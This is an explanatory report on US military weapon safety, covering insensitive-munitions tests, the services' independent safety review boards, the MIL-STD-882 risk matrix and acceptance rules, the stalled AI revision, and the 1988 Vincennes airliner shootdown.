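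The slow-heating cook-off test can produce a more violent reaction than the fuel-fire test. A fuel fire ignites the outside of the charge while the middle is still cool, whereas gradual heating brings much of the charge close to its ignition temperature before any of it reacts.

The last two tests allow an explosion, presumably because the stimulus is so severe. An explosion could still kill anyone nearby, but the aim is to prevent chains of detonations like those in the depots at Qui Nhon and Da Nang.

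In the 1994 edition's bullet test, testers fired one to three .50-calibre armour-piercing bullets at about 850 metres per second, in two trials. They aimed at the most sensitive material not separated from the main charge by a safety device in one trial, and at the place most sensitive to shock, usually the ignition system, in the other. Aiming at the weakest points makes the test more demanding, but two trials are very few. Even if both trials tested the same thing, two passes would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 78 per cent. Reviewers therefore also rely on laboratory tests of the explosive, computer models and expert judgement. Before the tests, engineers assess which threats a munition will meet during its life, and they may drop a test that does not apply or add another.

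### Waivers, costs and results

The Navy has always accepted some munitions that fail the tests. Beauregard wrote that it granted waivers when an improvement was unavailable or unaffordable, as it did for the bombs that passed every test except sympathetic detonation. The sponsor had to start work on fixing the fault, and a Navy council reviewed the waiver every year.

Under the arrangements that Tomasello and colleagues described, as they stood in 2018, non-compliant munitions are approved in larger batches. Each office that buys munitions submits a plan for improving them. Once the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a body of senior officers, approves the plan, the office may buy the non-compliant munitions listed in it for two years. A munition outside the plans needs a separate waiver. The plans show which munitions fail and which office is responsible for them, but a munition can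 go on failing from one plan to the next. The Navy's development process alone can take up to 15 years.

Large rocket motors were among the hardest cases. Beauregard explained that a motor usually contains far more propellant than the warhead contains explosive, and that work on less sensitive propellants began some 15 years after work on warheads. Large underwater warheads also remained a problem. Designers have to preserve range and destructive power, so the policy calls for the least sensitive material that still meets the weapon's performance requirements. Some programme managers objected to any change, and Beauregard complained that they still considered the old TNT-based explosives the cheapest and best.

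The research has been fairly cheap. The U.S. Navy's *PE 0603609N* (2017), a budget document, records about $223 million for its insensitive munitions development programme before 2016, and roughly $8 million to $9 million a year after that. The losses on Forrestal and Enterprise came to more than $256 million in 1960s prices, or several times that today. But the budget line excludes other research programmes and the extra cost of producing the improved weapons, so it does not show the policy's full cost.

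It is harder to say how many losses the policy has prevented. The Navy adopted it 15 years after the Enterprise fire, which Cox called the last major conflagration on an American carrier, so the absence of major fires began before the policy. In those 15 years the Navy trained far more sailors to fight fires and began to install systems that could flood a flight deck with foam or water, and these measures may explain much of the improvement. Britain's Ordnance Board only forecast that insensitive munitions would reduce casualties and losses of ammunition. The test results are better evidence for the munitions themselves, because they compare the same bomb with two fillings.

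The improved bomb is meant to do the same damage to its target as the old one but react less violently to fire, bullets and nearby explosions. This is possible because the shock from a working fuze is physically different from most of what a bomb is exposed to in an accident. A less sensitive filling does not protect against a thief who has a complete weapon. Removing dangerous knowledge from an AI model would be a different kind of measure because it would remove the capability itself.

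## Independent safety boards for weapons

For decades the US Navy left the safety of weapon designs mainly to manufacturers and to the programme offices that developed and bought its weapons. A programme office has a budget and a delivery date, and fixing a dangerous design can make it miss both. Kratovil, who headed the Navy's weapons and explosives safety office, wrote in *Department of the Navy Risk Management Program* (1998) that the offices and manufacturers gave little consideration to formal safety studies, analyses and tests.

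The Navy set up the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board in 1968, after the panel that investigated the July 1967 fire on USS Forrestal recommended a change. The board first met on 22 May 1968, to review the device that sets off the warhead of the Mark 48 torpedo. The fire on USS Enterprise can't have prompted the board, because it happened almost eight months after that meeting, though the Navy fuze engineer Gabriel Soto listed it in a 2011 presentation among the accidents behind the Navy's ordnance safety programme.

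According to Soto's summary of the Forrestal accident, two teams had each bypassed one safeguard on the rocket, thinking the other safeguard would still work. People responsible for only part of a weapon can easily make this mistake, which is one reason to have somebody review the whole weapon.

The Air Force had started earlier. The Department of the Air Force (2025), in *Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board*, traces its board to a safety group it formed in September 1965, four months after a disaster at Bien Hoa air base in South Vietnam.

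### The boards of the three services

The Army divides the work among several boards, as the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity's *Weapons Systems and Explosives Safety in a Joint Warfighting Environment* (2005) explains. One certifies fuzes and another reviews ignition systems. A Materiel Release Board makes a final check for unresolved hazards. The main boards are:

| Board | Who sits on it | What it can issue |
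|---|---|---|
| Navy Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board | Staff from the Navy's buying commands, the fleet, the Marine Corps and safety, health and bomb disposal offices | Agreement or disagreement with the design, and recommendations |
| Air Force Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board | One voting member from each of 14 commands | Approval for flight tests; a recommendation on whether to certify the weapon for use |
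| Army Fuze Safety Review Board | Technical and safety experts | Certification of the fuze design, which goes to the officials who decide whether the programme continues |

The Navy board's charter bars members from having any responsibility for the design, production or use of the system they review. Kratovil wrote that they must concentrate on safety and rely on the programme office to make sure the weapon performs.

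Members of the Air Force board try to agree unanimously and vote openly if they can't. The chair votes only to break a tie, and the losing side may add a minority report to the minutes. Any member can have a weapon taken off the agenda by stating that there was too little time to review it. The board has three scheduled meetings a year, so removal could delay a weapon by months unless the programme pays for members to travel to an extra meeting.

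### A missile fuze on its way through Navy review

Safety review of a new weapon, such as an air-launched Navy missile with a new fuze, can begin before anyone has designed it. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) described a Pentagon guide under which officials reviewed and endorsed the documents that set out what a new weapon must do.

In *Design Methodology for Safe and Arm Devices*, Sauerlaender (2001) says the board first sees the fuze design at a courtesy briefing, after engineers have chosen a concept but before they have built a prototype. Members can therefore raise concerns while the design is still easy to change. If the missile's users want something that conflicts with a safety rule, the designers must explain to them the possible harm. The two groups then decide together what to do and record their reasons for the board.

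Two technical panels, which the board created in the late 1980s, then examine the details. One covers fuzes and ignition systems, and the other covers safety-critical software and programmable devices. Soto, who sat on the fuze panel, explained that the programme must send the panel a data package 21 days before a formal review. The panel spends four to six hours with the programme's staff and at least two more in private. At the end, it gives the staff draft findings, which become final only when the full board accepts them.

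A fuze complies with a requirement if it meets the wording or, in the panel's judgement, the intent. If it doesn't comply, the programme can continue, but its staff must identify the resulting hazard, estimate its risk, consider ways to reduce it and ask the appropriate authority to accept what remains. For example, a missile may have to arm so close to the aircraft that launches it that its fragments have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting that aircraft. The designers can't remove that risk without changing what the missile is for, so someone senior has to decide whether to accept it.

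Engineers next build 40 to 50 fuzes for formal qualification tests. In Sauerlaender's account, the board then approves the fuze for operational testing, in which future users try out the whole weapon, and later gives final approval for service. Kratovil counted four board reviews in an ideal programme. The board may review the weapon again years later after an accident, a change by its makers, or a problem found in checks on stored weapons.

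### No secrets from the reviewers

A manufacturer must show the boards the details of its fuze, even if it wants to protect them from competitors. Redington wrote that each service's fuze reviewers need "intimate knowledge of how the fuze works (no secret sauce)".

The data package submitted to the Navy panel includes mechanical drawings or circuit diagrams of the safety features and identifies every source of energy and every explosive in the design. The programme must also supply its fault tree, the assumptions behind it and an independent assessment of it. A manufacturer that relies on a new fuze's similarity to an older one has to justify the comparison.

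Reviewers need this much detail because a summary can hide a common-cause failure. On a simple block diagram, two sensors may appear as separate boxes that each release one lock. Only the circuit diagram would show that both sensors draw power from the same regulator, so a fault there could release both locks.

Testing the fuze without examining its design would not be enough. *Fuze and ISD Qualification*, a 2007 presentation on a joint effort to standardise fuze tests, proposed putting at least 30 fuzes through a sequence of vibration, humidity and extreme temperatures. Even if all 30 passed, the result would rule out only failure rates above 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so the evidence that the fuze is safe has to come mostly from its design.

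Air Force safety studies may contain proprietary information, but the Air Force restricts who receives it, and staff must mark it and either encrypt or password-protect it before sending it electronically. For highly classified programmes, the chair chooses a special group of reviewers. Secrecy can therefore reduce the number of people who check a design, which is a drawback even if those people see everything. Outside evaluators of AI models also depend on how much a developer shows them.

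### Whether a board can stop a weapon

Formally, the Navy's board (the WSESRB) only advises. Kratovil wrote that it has neither the authority nor the intention to "impede the normal progress of a weapon acquisition". But he also quoted the Navy's rule that no weapon may go on to shipboard or aircraft testing, or to production approval, without "an appropriate WSESRB review". The rule does not require the review to be favourable.

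The board's disagreement still matters because a programme manager cannot personally accept the more serious risks. An assistant secretary of the Navy decides whether to accept the highest ones. A manager who wants to ignore the board may therefore have to ask a superior to accept a risk that the Navy's own experts have described in writing. This probably explains why Sauerlaender, writing for designers, called the board's decisions "approval".

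The Air Force has a stronger control, which requires its chief of safety to certify every new non-nuclear munition before it enters the inventory. The chief, who works outside the offices that buy weapons, acts on the board's recommendation but can reject it. The chief can also withdraw certification from a weapon already in service if its safety features prove inadequate. The board will not recommend certification until published instructions for storing, loading and disposing of the weapon are available to crews.

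The control has gaps, however. Once the members and chair sign the minutes of a favourable review, commanders may use the weapon "at risk" while they wait for the chief's decision. And if the board can't find a way to reduce a hazard enough, another authority may accept the risk.

### Joint reviews of shared weapons

The boards developed separately, and their requirements differed in ways that were hard to justify. As of 2007, the Navy required a jolt test, which subjects a fuze to repeated blows, but not a jumble test, which tumbles it in a rotating box. The Air Force required the jumble test but not the jolt test. The Army required both, but only for fuzes with a barrier in the explosive path.

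In 2011 the Pentagon issued DoD Instruction 5000.69, which requires a joint review of any weapon that two or more services will use. The Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014) sets out the procedure. The programme sends the boards a safety data package at least 45 days before the review, and its manager normally has two hours to present the technical case. The services' fuze and software specialists can hold their own joint meetings beforehand.

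The boards sign one set of findings, but each may record a separate position. This is useful because a risk that is tolerable at a desert airfield may be intolerable on a ship. If the boards cannot agree, each board's chair describes the risk for their service. The programme manager then takes the dispute to officials in the services' acquisition organisations, who may accept the risk. If they do, the manager must document any limits on how crews may use, carry or store the weapon.

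### The 2025 route for urgent needs

On 13 November 2025 the Air Force's chief of safety created a faster route for weapons that commanders need urgently and that cannot get through the normal process in time. The full board does not have to meet. Its chair decides which members take part and signs a memorandum listing the weapon's hazards, how often each is likely to occur and any existing precautions. Other authorities, such as the office responsible for the aircraft, use the memorandum to work out the risk to the whole system. Someone with operational authority then decides whether to accept that risk.

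The route weakens collective review, but under the same memorandum only the board may assign the probability of a hazard in the munition itself. Suppose the board decides that a warhead will detonate accidentally once in 100,000 uses. The aircraft's engineers may argue that a new loading procedure makes deaths less likely, but they may not change the warhead's figure without the chair's written agreement. The chief attributed the changes to "recent lessons learned", which suggests there had been disputes over who could lower such figures.

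A weapon's programme manager must begin seeking full certification for permanent use within 180 days of the memorandum on that weapon. A manager who cannot meet the deadline must consult the chair, so the deadline is flexible. The new rules were due to lapse after a year unless the Air Force revised its permanent instruction sooner.

### How independent the boards are

The boards are independent of the programme office but not of the service that wants the weapon. The Navy's chair comes from an office under Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys weapons. Air Force members must present their own command's position, and the commands that will use a weapon must be represented when the board reviews it. Those commands have an interest in getting the weapon, but they also have a reason to be careful, since their own crews will load it and fly with it.

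Another constraint is that few people know enough about fuzes to review one. Of the 14 people Soto listed on the Navy's fuze panel in 2011, six worked at the China Lake laboratory, which also develops fuzes. A reviewer who had no part in a design may still be judging a colleague's work.

The Navy's programme offices also produce all the data for their own safety reviews. The Air Force gives its board more help. A system safety office at Eglin Air Force Base carries out most of the studies, although the office still depends on the programme for design details. In joint reviews, the programme pays for the reviewers' work and travel. This is less of a concern because a programme cannot switch to a more lenient board. The Air Force does not accept another service's certification in place of its own unless the two services reviewed the weapon jointly.

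It is hard to establish how much difference the boards make, and most published accounts come from their own staff. Kratovil reported about 55 formal reviews a year, but that number doesn't measure how effective the reviews were. A count of rejected weapons would also be misleading, because much of the boards' influence comes before a formal decision. Soto described technical assistance meetings that produce no findings or minutes, so a designer could drop a dangerous idea after reviewers objected to it, and there would be no record of the objection.

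The Army fuze board's concession on air-burst shells, which Janow described, is better evidence. The board did not insist on the standard, but before it accepted the design, it obtained evidence that the designers might not otherwise have produced.

Militaries can also waive safety restrictions in wartime. When USS Dwight D. Eisenhower carried Army helicopters in September 1994, the Navy did not allow "hot tube loading", a method of loading their rockets. In late 2001, Army special forces aboard USS Kitty Hawk for the war in Afghanistan received a waiver for the same method and another for munitions without thermal protection, although heat had set off the first warhead in the Enterprise fire. The Ordnance Safety & Security Activity did not attribute these decisions to the Navy's board, and they concerned handling aboard ship, not the approval of a new design. The Pentagon later spent about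 $1 million on a project that ended in March 2005 to develop shipboard procedures for loading the rockets.

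## How MIL-STD-882 rates and accepts risk, 1969 to today

A safety board can describe the risk that remains in a weapon, but a named authority must make the formal decision to expose people to it. This decision is called risk acceptance, and the risk's rating under MIL-STD-882 determines how senior the authority must be.

The first edition of MIL-STD-882 dates from 15 July 1969, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). It made a safety programme mandatory for everything the Department of Defense bought. *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008) describes the later changes. Revision A, in 1977, added categories for the likelihood of an accident to the existing categories for its severity, and made the acceptance of risk central. Revision B, in 1984, was the first to treat software in some detail. Revision C, in 1993, merged the software work with the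 rest of the hazard analysis.

Revision D came out of a wider effort to specify what the Pentagon wanted and let contractors decide how to achieve it. The Department of Defense's *MIL STD 882D System Safety* (2000) moved the descriptions of individual safety tasks to a separate reference library. Government and industry both wanted them back in the standard so that people writing contracts could simply cite them. Revision E, which Smith had expected in mid-2009, restored them in May 2012. Each task binds a contractor only if the contract names it, but the definitions and the general process apply regardless.

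### The eight steps

The process is the same for a truck or a bomb. For a new aircraft bomb, it would run roughly as follows:

1. The programme manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards and which safety requirements apply to the bomb.
2. They look for hazards at every stage of the bomb's life, using accident records and experience with similar weapons. They might find that a stray current could fire the detonator during loading. They enter this in a hazard tracking system, which the contractor and the government can both consult.
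3. They rate the risk as it stands.
4. They list possible ways to reduce it and estimate how much each would help.
5. They choose among these, weighing cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and put them into the design.
6. They check by analysis, inspection, demonstration or test that the measures are in place and work.
7. The appropriate official accepts the remaining risk before crews handle the bomb.
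8. The programme office keeps the record up to date until disposal. If an accident shows that the risk is higher than anyone thought, an official has to accept it again.

One weapon may need several acceptances, for example one for a test flight and another for general use.

### Severity, probability and the matrix

The Department of Defense sorts mishaps into four categories of severity. Any one of the outcomes in a row is enough to put a mishap in that category:

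| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
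| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Engineers then choose a probability level and read the risk from a matrix. The numerical ranges below come from an appendix and are only examples. Programmes without good data may rely on verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item" for the Remote level.

| Probability level | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
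|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | Impossible | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

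Suppose engineers estimate that a bomb has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding during loading over its life. One death is enough to make the mishap Catastrophic, and 1 in 100,000 is Remote, so the risk is Serious. If a better fuze cuts the chance to 1 in 2 million, the probability level becomes Improbable and the risk becomes Medium. A fuze that just met the usual limit of 1 in a million would still leave the bomb at Remote, because Improbable covers only chances below 1 in a million.

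Reducing the probability further, even to one in a billion, leaves the risk at Medium. As long as the explosion could kill someone, the rating drops below Medium only if the programme eliminates the hazard, so that the mishap cannot happen. The department does not let a programme reach that level through any amount of training, warnings or protective equipment.

### No row for a hit on the target

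The matrix does not cover the same bomb exploding on its intended target, because both scales rate mishaps and a mishap is unintentional. If an engineer entered that explosion anyway, a bomb that works 99.5 per cent of the time would be rated Catastrophic and Frequent, which is a High risk, and making the bomb less reliable could lower that rating.

Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Inherent Risk*, reached the same conclusion from civilian car safety, where engineers assume that less risk is always better. They pointed out that applying this assumption strictly to a weapon would deprive it of its purpose. They proposed separating three kinds of risk, using an air-defence missile as their example:

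| Source of harm | Example | How to manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended harm from the system | Debris from an interception falls on a house, or the missile launches without a command | Reduce it, as in civilian engineering |
| Intended harm from the system | The missile destroys an attacking aircraft | Military decisions and the law of armed conflict |
| The outside threat | The aircraft gets through because there was no missile | Compare having the system with not having it |

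MIL-STD-882E omits the comparison in the last row. It rates what a weapon might do by accident but not what might happen without the weapon. Braun and colleagues argued that the outside threat is the only real justification for introducing the other two risks, but acknowledged that this threat is extremely hard to calculate because it depends on what an adversary will do. A weapon can take decades to develop, so a risk that looked unreasonable when design began may look acceptable by the time the weapon enters service, or the reverse.

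### The order of precedence

Engineers have to consider ways of reducing risk in a fixed order, from most to least effective. They first try to eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material. If that isn't feasible, they change the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, as the Navy did by filling bombs with a less sensitive explosive. The third option is to add engineered features or devices that interrupt the accident, such as the barrier in a fuze. The fourth is to add warning devices, such as a heat alarm in a magazine. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on these alone where a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical.

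The last place on the list reflects how often people make mistakes. The US Air Force's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026) includes rules for its Arnold test complex that put human error at 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 for safety-critical work. Engineers there who rely on human action as a major safeguard therefore can't claim a mishap probability lower than Occasional. On the department's matrix, that would leave a fatal hazard rated High.

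Engineers cannot design the explosive out of a bomb, but they can divide the overall danger into many specific hazards and eliminate some of them completely. For example, taking the fuze's arming energy from the launch removes the hazard of a charged battery in storage.

For the rest, they have to use the remaining measures, so they rely more on fuzes, cases, packaging and crew procedures, and on the tests that show whether these work. As a result, a finished bomb will almost certainly keep at least one potentially fatal hazard rated Medium or above for its whole life, and some official will have accepted the risk.

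### Rating software by how much it controls

Engineers rate software by combining the severity of the possible mishap with the degree of control the software has. The department does not allow programmes to use severity and probability alone, because it considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. It also considers that probability impossible to base on historical data, since most software is written for one application.

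The two together determine the minimum amount of work, which the department calls the level of rigour. The last column applies to software that could contribute to a Catastrophic mishap:

| Control category | What the software does | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no chance for anyone or anything to step in | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
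| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays a warning on which an operator must act at once | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | The same, without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Gives safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
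| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the category |

Less severe mishaps require less work. If the worst outcome is Negligible, safety-specific tests are enough for any of the first four categories.

Aircraft software that released a bomb by itself would be in category 1. If the software could only propose a release, and the pilot and an independent switch both had to complete it, it would probably be in category 3. Designers can therefore reduce the required analysis by giving software less control, but only if the other safeguards are really independent.

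A programme that skips the required work must count the resulting uncertainty as risk. For the most critical software, the manager must either pay for the work or record the software's contribution to risk as High and seek acceptance at that level. MIL-STD-882E lets a contractor gain confidence in software by analysing it, whereas the Army's fuze board assumes that software will fail.

If the work uncovers a defect, the department suggests rating the risk by how many safeguards remain to keep the defect from causing a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The risk is High if no independent interlock remains, Serious if one interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain, and Low if three remain.

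### Who may accept the risk

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) specifies which official accepts each level of risk. A service's most senior acquisition official accepts High risks. An official at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts Serious risks. The programme manager accepts Medium and Low risks. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no replacement for these rules up to April 2026.

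A representative of the weapon's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. The representative must be at a level equivalent to the accepting official's, which should make refusing easier. For a test, the representative comes from the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed.

Moving the explosion during loading one step in the matrix changes who can accept the risk. If it is rated Remote, a programme executive officer decides and the users must agree. If it is rated Improbable, one step lower, the programme manager can accept the risk without the users' formal agreement, although the accident would kill the same loaders. The US Air Force (2023), in rules for the centre that manages most of its aircraft programmes, allows but does not require managers to send a risk to a higher official than its rating calls for, for example because the risk is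 highly visible.

Braun and colleagues noted that the people a weapon endangers may not be the people who decide about it. Debris from an air-defence battery could hit families living nearby, but the user representative comes from a military command and does not speak for them.

### Criticism of the matrix, and some replies

The matrix's categories are very broad. An accident that kills one person gets the same severity rating as one that kills a thousand. In the example probability ranges, Remote spans a factor of 1,000, while Probable and Occasional each span a factor of 10. An Improbable death and a Remote injury that causes one lost working day both count as Medium risks.

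Engineers can also change a rating by changing the period that the probability covers. If crews load a bomb twenty times during its life, a 1 in 100,000 lifetime chance of an explosion is about 1 in 2 million per loading. The lifetime figure gives a Serious risk, while the figure per loading gives a Medium one. The rules for the Arnold complex call a hazard's probability "without meaning unless it is attached to a specific exposure period" and require engineers to state the period. MIL-STD-882E also requires programmes to document their numerical definitions of probability.

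Even with the period stated, the same word can mean different probabilities in different offices. The Air Force's 2023 rules suggest their own probability ranges for each flight hour, sortie or use. On that scale, a fatal accident with a 1 in 5,000 chance per sortie is Probable, which makes it a High risk. It would be Remote, and so only a Serious risk, on the example scale in MIL-STD-882E. The Air Force's stricter scale makes sense for aircraft that fly thousands of times, but a reader who sees only the word "Remote" can't tell which scale was used.

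Rating hazards one at a time can also understate a weapon's total risk. Suppose a weapon has a hundred separate fatal hazards, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million. Each is Medium, and the programme manager may accept them all. If they are independent, the chance that at least one leads to an accident is about 1 in 20,000, which would be Serious as a single hazard. Braun and colleagues argued that engineers need this kind of total where they cannot foresee every event. They also cited Koopman and Widen's warning that a good total can hide unacceptable behaviour in particular conditions. A careful programme would therefore look at both the total and the behaviour in particular conditions.

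Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes the more basic objection that probabilistic methods do not guarantee safety, and that a system built from reliable parts or software can still be dangerous. These are among the lessons of hers that Green (2023) presented to system safety engineers in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, using a summary by another researcher, Roel Dobbe. The software rules in MIL-STD-882E already reflect part of this objection. The Arnold complex goes further and recommends that engineers consider Leveson's own method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, for hazards in software and control systems, though they must still enter the results in a risk matrix.

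*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) argues that MIL-STD-882E does little to define which mitigation strategies suit which level of risk, and proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, a car safety standard. MIL-STD-882E is vague on this partly because it uses one method for trucks, satellites and bombs.

The Pentagon has defended the matrix mainly by continuing to require it. Hales reported that when a joint working group looked for a private standard to replace MIL-STD-882E, it identified 31 candidates and found only one worth evaluating in full, GEIA-STD-0010A. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory matrix and did not require anyone to approve a risk before people were exposed to it. This is a reasonable defence of using the matrix to decide who must approve a risk, since a crude rule that everyone shares can do that, but a weaker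 defence of using it to measure danger.

### Revision F and the missing guidance on AI

The Air Force, which maintains the standard for the whole department, drafted a Revision F in January 2021. According to the draft's cover letter, which Green quoted, software safety analysis had long assumed that software was deterministic, always responding to the same input in the same way. Machine learning had broken that assumption, and the existing guidance was "woefully lacking". The draft added some safety tasks for contractors who use AI, but its scale for rating how critical an AI function is, the counterpart to the software table, was unfinished.

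The software rules are also hard to apply to AI. Their strictest level requires engineers to analyse the code, but a trained model's behaviour depends mostly on what it learned from data. Green listed causes of failure that a code review could easily miss, including mislabelled training examples and rare situations absent from the data. He also described fourteen tasks that Bruce Nagy, at the Navy's China Lake laboratory, had drawn up for checking AI functions, from requirements to testing.

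In February 2021, the department decided to set up the working group that later rejected GEIA-STD-0010A, instead of publishing the draft. Federal agencies must use private standards where practical, so in March 2023 the council that oversees defence standards told the group to ask standards bodies what else they could offer. The council also wanted a list of the gaps in MIL-STD-882E, which the group expected to take two or three months. Meanwhile, the department issued the 2023 change, which dealt with civilian harm and did not fill the gap on AI.

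DeLuca and Vega reported that by October 2024 the group's technical experts had identified 62 gaps and ranked them by priority. The department could still replace or cancel the standard. If it kept the standard, the Air Force would publish Revision F in increments and then decide what to leave for a Revision G.

Revision F does not seem to have appeared. GlobalSpec lists the 2023 change as the current edition, and the Arnold complex's rules of May 2026 still rely on it. The Pentagon has issued some separate guidance on AI, including a February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems.

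Other engineers have begun to adapt the standard to AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that applied it to language models but added new severity categories, harms and losses. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) keeps the standard's four severity names but changes their meaning for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. In that paper, a failure is Catastrophic if it compromises the whole process and requires people to halt it, whether or not anyone is hurt. The scale still rates only failures, so it doesn't cover an agent that competently helps with a harmful request.

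## Weapons that worked and hit the wrong target: 1988 and 2003

A missile can meet every fuze and explosives standard and still hit the wrong target. The US Navy shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger airliner, over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army missiles killed the two-man crew of a British Tornado on 23 March and the pilot of an American F/A-18 on 2 April. In all three cases the missiles worked, but the crews who fired them had misidentified the aircraft.

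### Seven minutes on USS Vincennes

USS Vincennes was a cruiser with Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and there were intelligence warnings of trouble over the 4 July weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, USS Stark, by mistake.

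Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The tapes recorded the aircraft's movements and its replies to "identification friend or foe" (IFF) queries, electronic signals that a transponder answers with a code. A Mode II code suggests a military aircraft, while any aircraft can answer in Mode III.

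| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft over the runway, 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, answering in Mode III | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | An operator announced a Mode II code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told its superiors it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away; one officer called out that it might be a commercial flight |
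| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers held his fire |
| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet, still climbing | An operator reported that it was descending and speeding up |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit, and the second hit a second later |

The airliner stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor and never descended before the missiles hit it. The ship's crew warned it repeatedly by radio, but called it an "unidentified aircraft" or an "Iranian fighter" on a certain course and speed. Fogarty thought pilots could not tell from these warnings which aircraft the crew meant. The airliner's pilot was probably talking to two air traffic control centres during the climb and not listening to the emergency frequency.

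The F-14 report probably began with an IFF set querying the wrong place. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but the set's range setting did not follow the selected aircraft, so for almost 90 seconds the set kept querying the area around the runway. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, and atmospheric conditions that day let radio signals carry unusually far. Aegis never linked a Mode II code to the airliner, but another operator tagged the plane as an F-14 on the ship's large screens, where everyone could see the label.

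The reports of falling altitude are harder to explain. They came mainly from a petty officer whose own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he unconsciously made the evidence fit the F-14 he expected. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Three other crew members supported his account, but it is not clear that they reached it independently. Some of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner did pass through that height, but 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

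A change of track number may have added to the confusion. Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, but another American ship, USS Sides, labelled it 4131, and the computers merged the two records under 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. At 06:52 an operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, while the friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The airliner never went much above 385 knots, but Vincennes later reported its speed as 445.

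Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing one number on the data link at the same time, but someone could still have entered the old number and read the wrong aircraft's figures. This remains only a possibility, because investigators could not recover what Rogers and his air-warfare adviser had called up on their own displays.

### What the displays made hard to see

Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four 42-inch-square screens. These showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. To check the altitude, an officer had to look down at a small panel of text on a console. Rogers normally left reading the panel to people he considered better trained to do it.

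His air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him. General George Crist, head of the command responsible for the region, wrote that a quick look would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. He was also talking to the ship's superiors by radio about the gunboats and the aircraft.

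Operators could not tell from the radar whether a contact was a large airliner or a small fighter. The adviser's screen showed the air corridor as a single line, without its width. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre, although the corridor extended ten miles to either side.

The crew also had trouble with the firing controls. One operator pressed a button more than twenty times to request a missile-guidance radar, because the officer who had to authorise it had not completed the sequence. That officer kept pressing "engage" despite repeated prompts to select a weapon. He was inexperienced, and had the post because Rogers had moved a better-qualified officer to the adviser's seat. Crist thought the move had removed a second check on what the captain heard.

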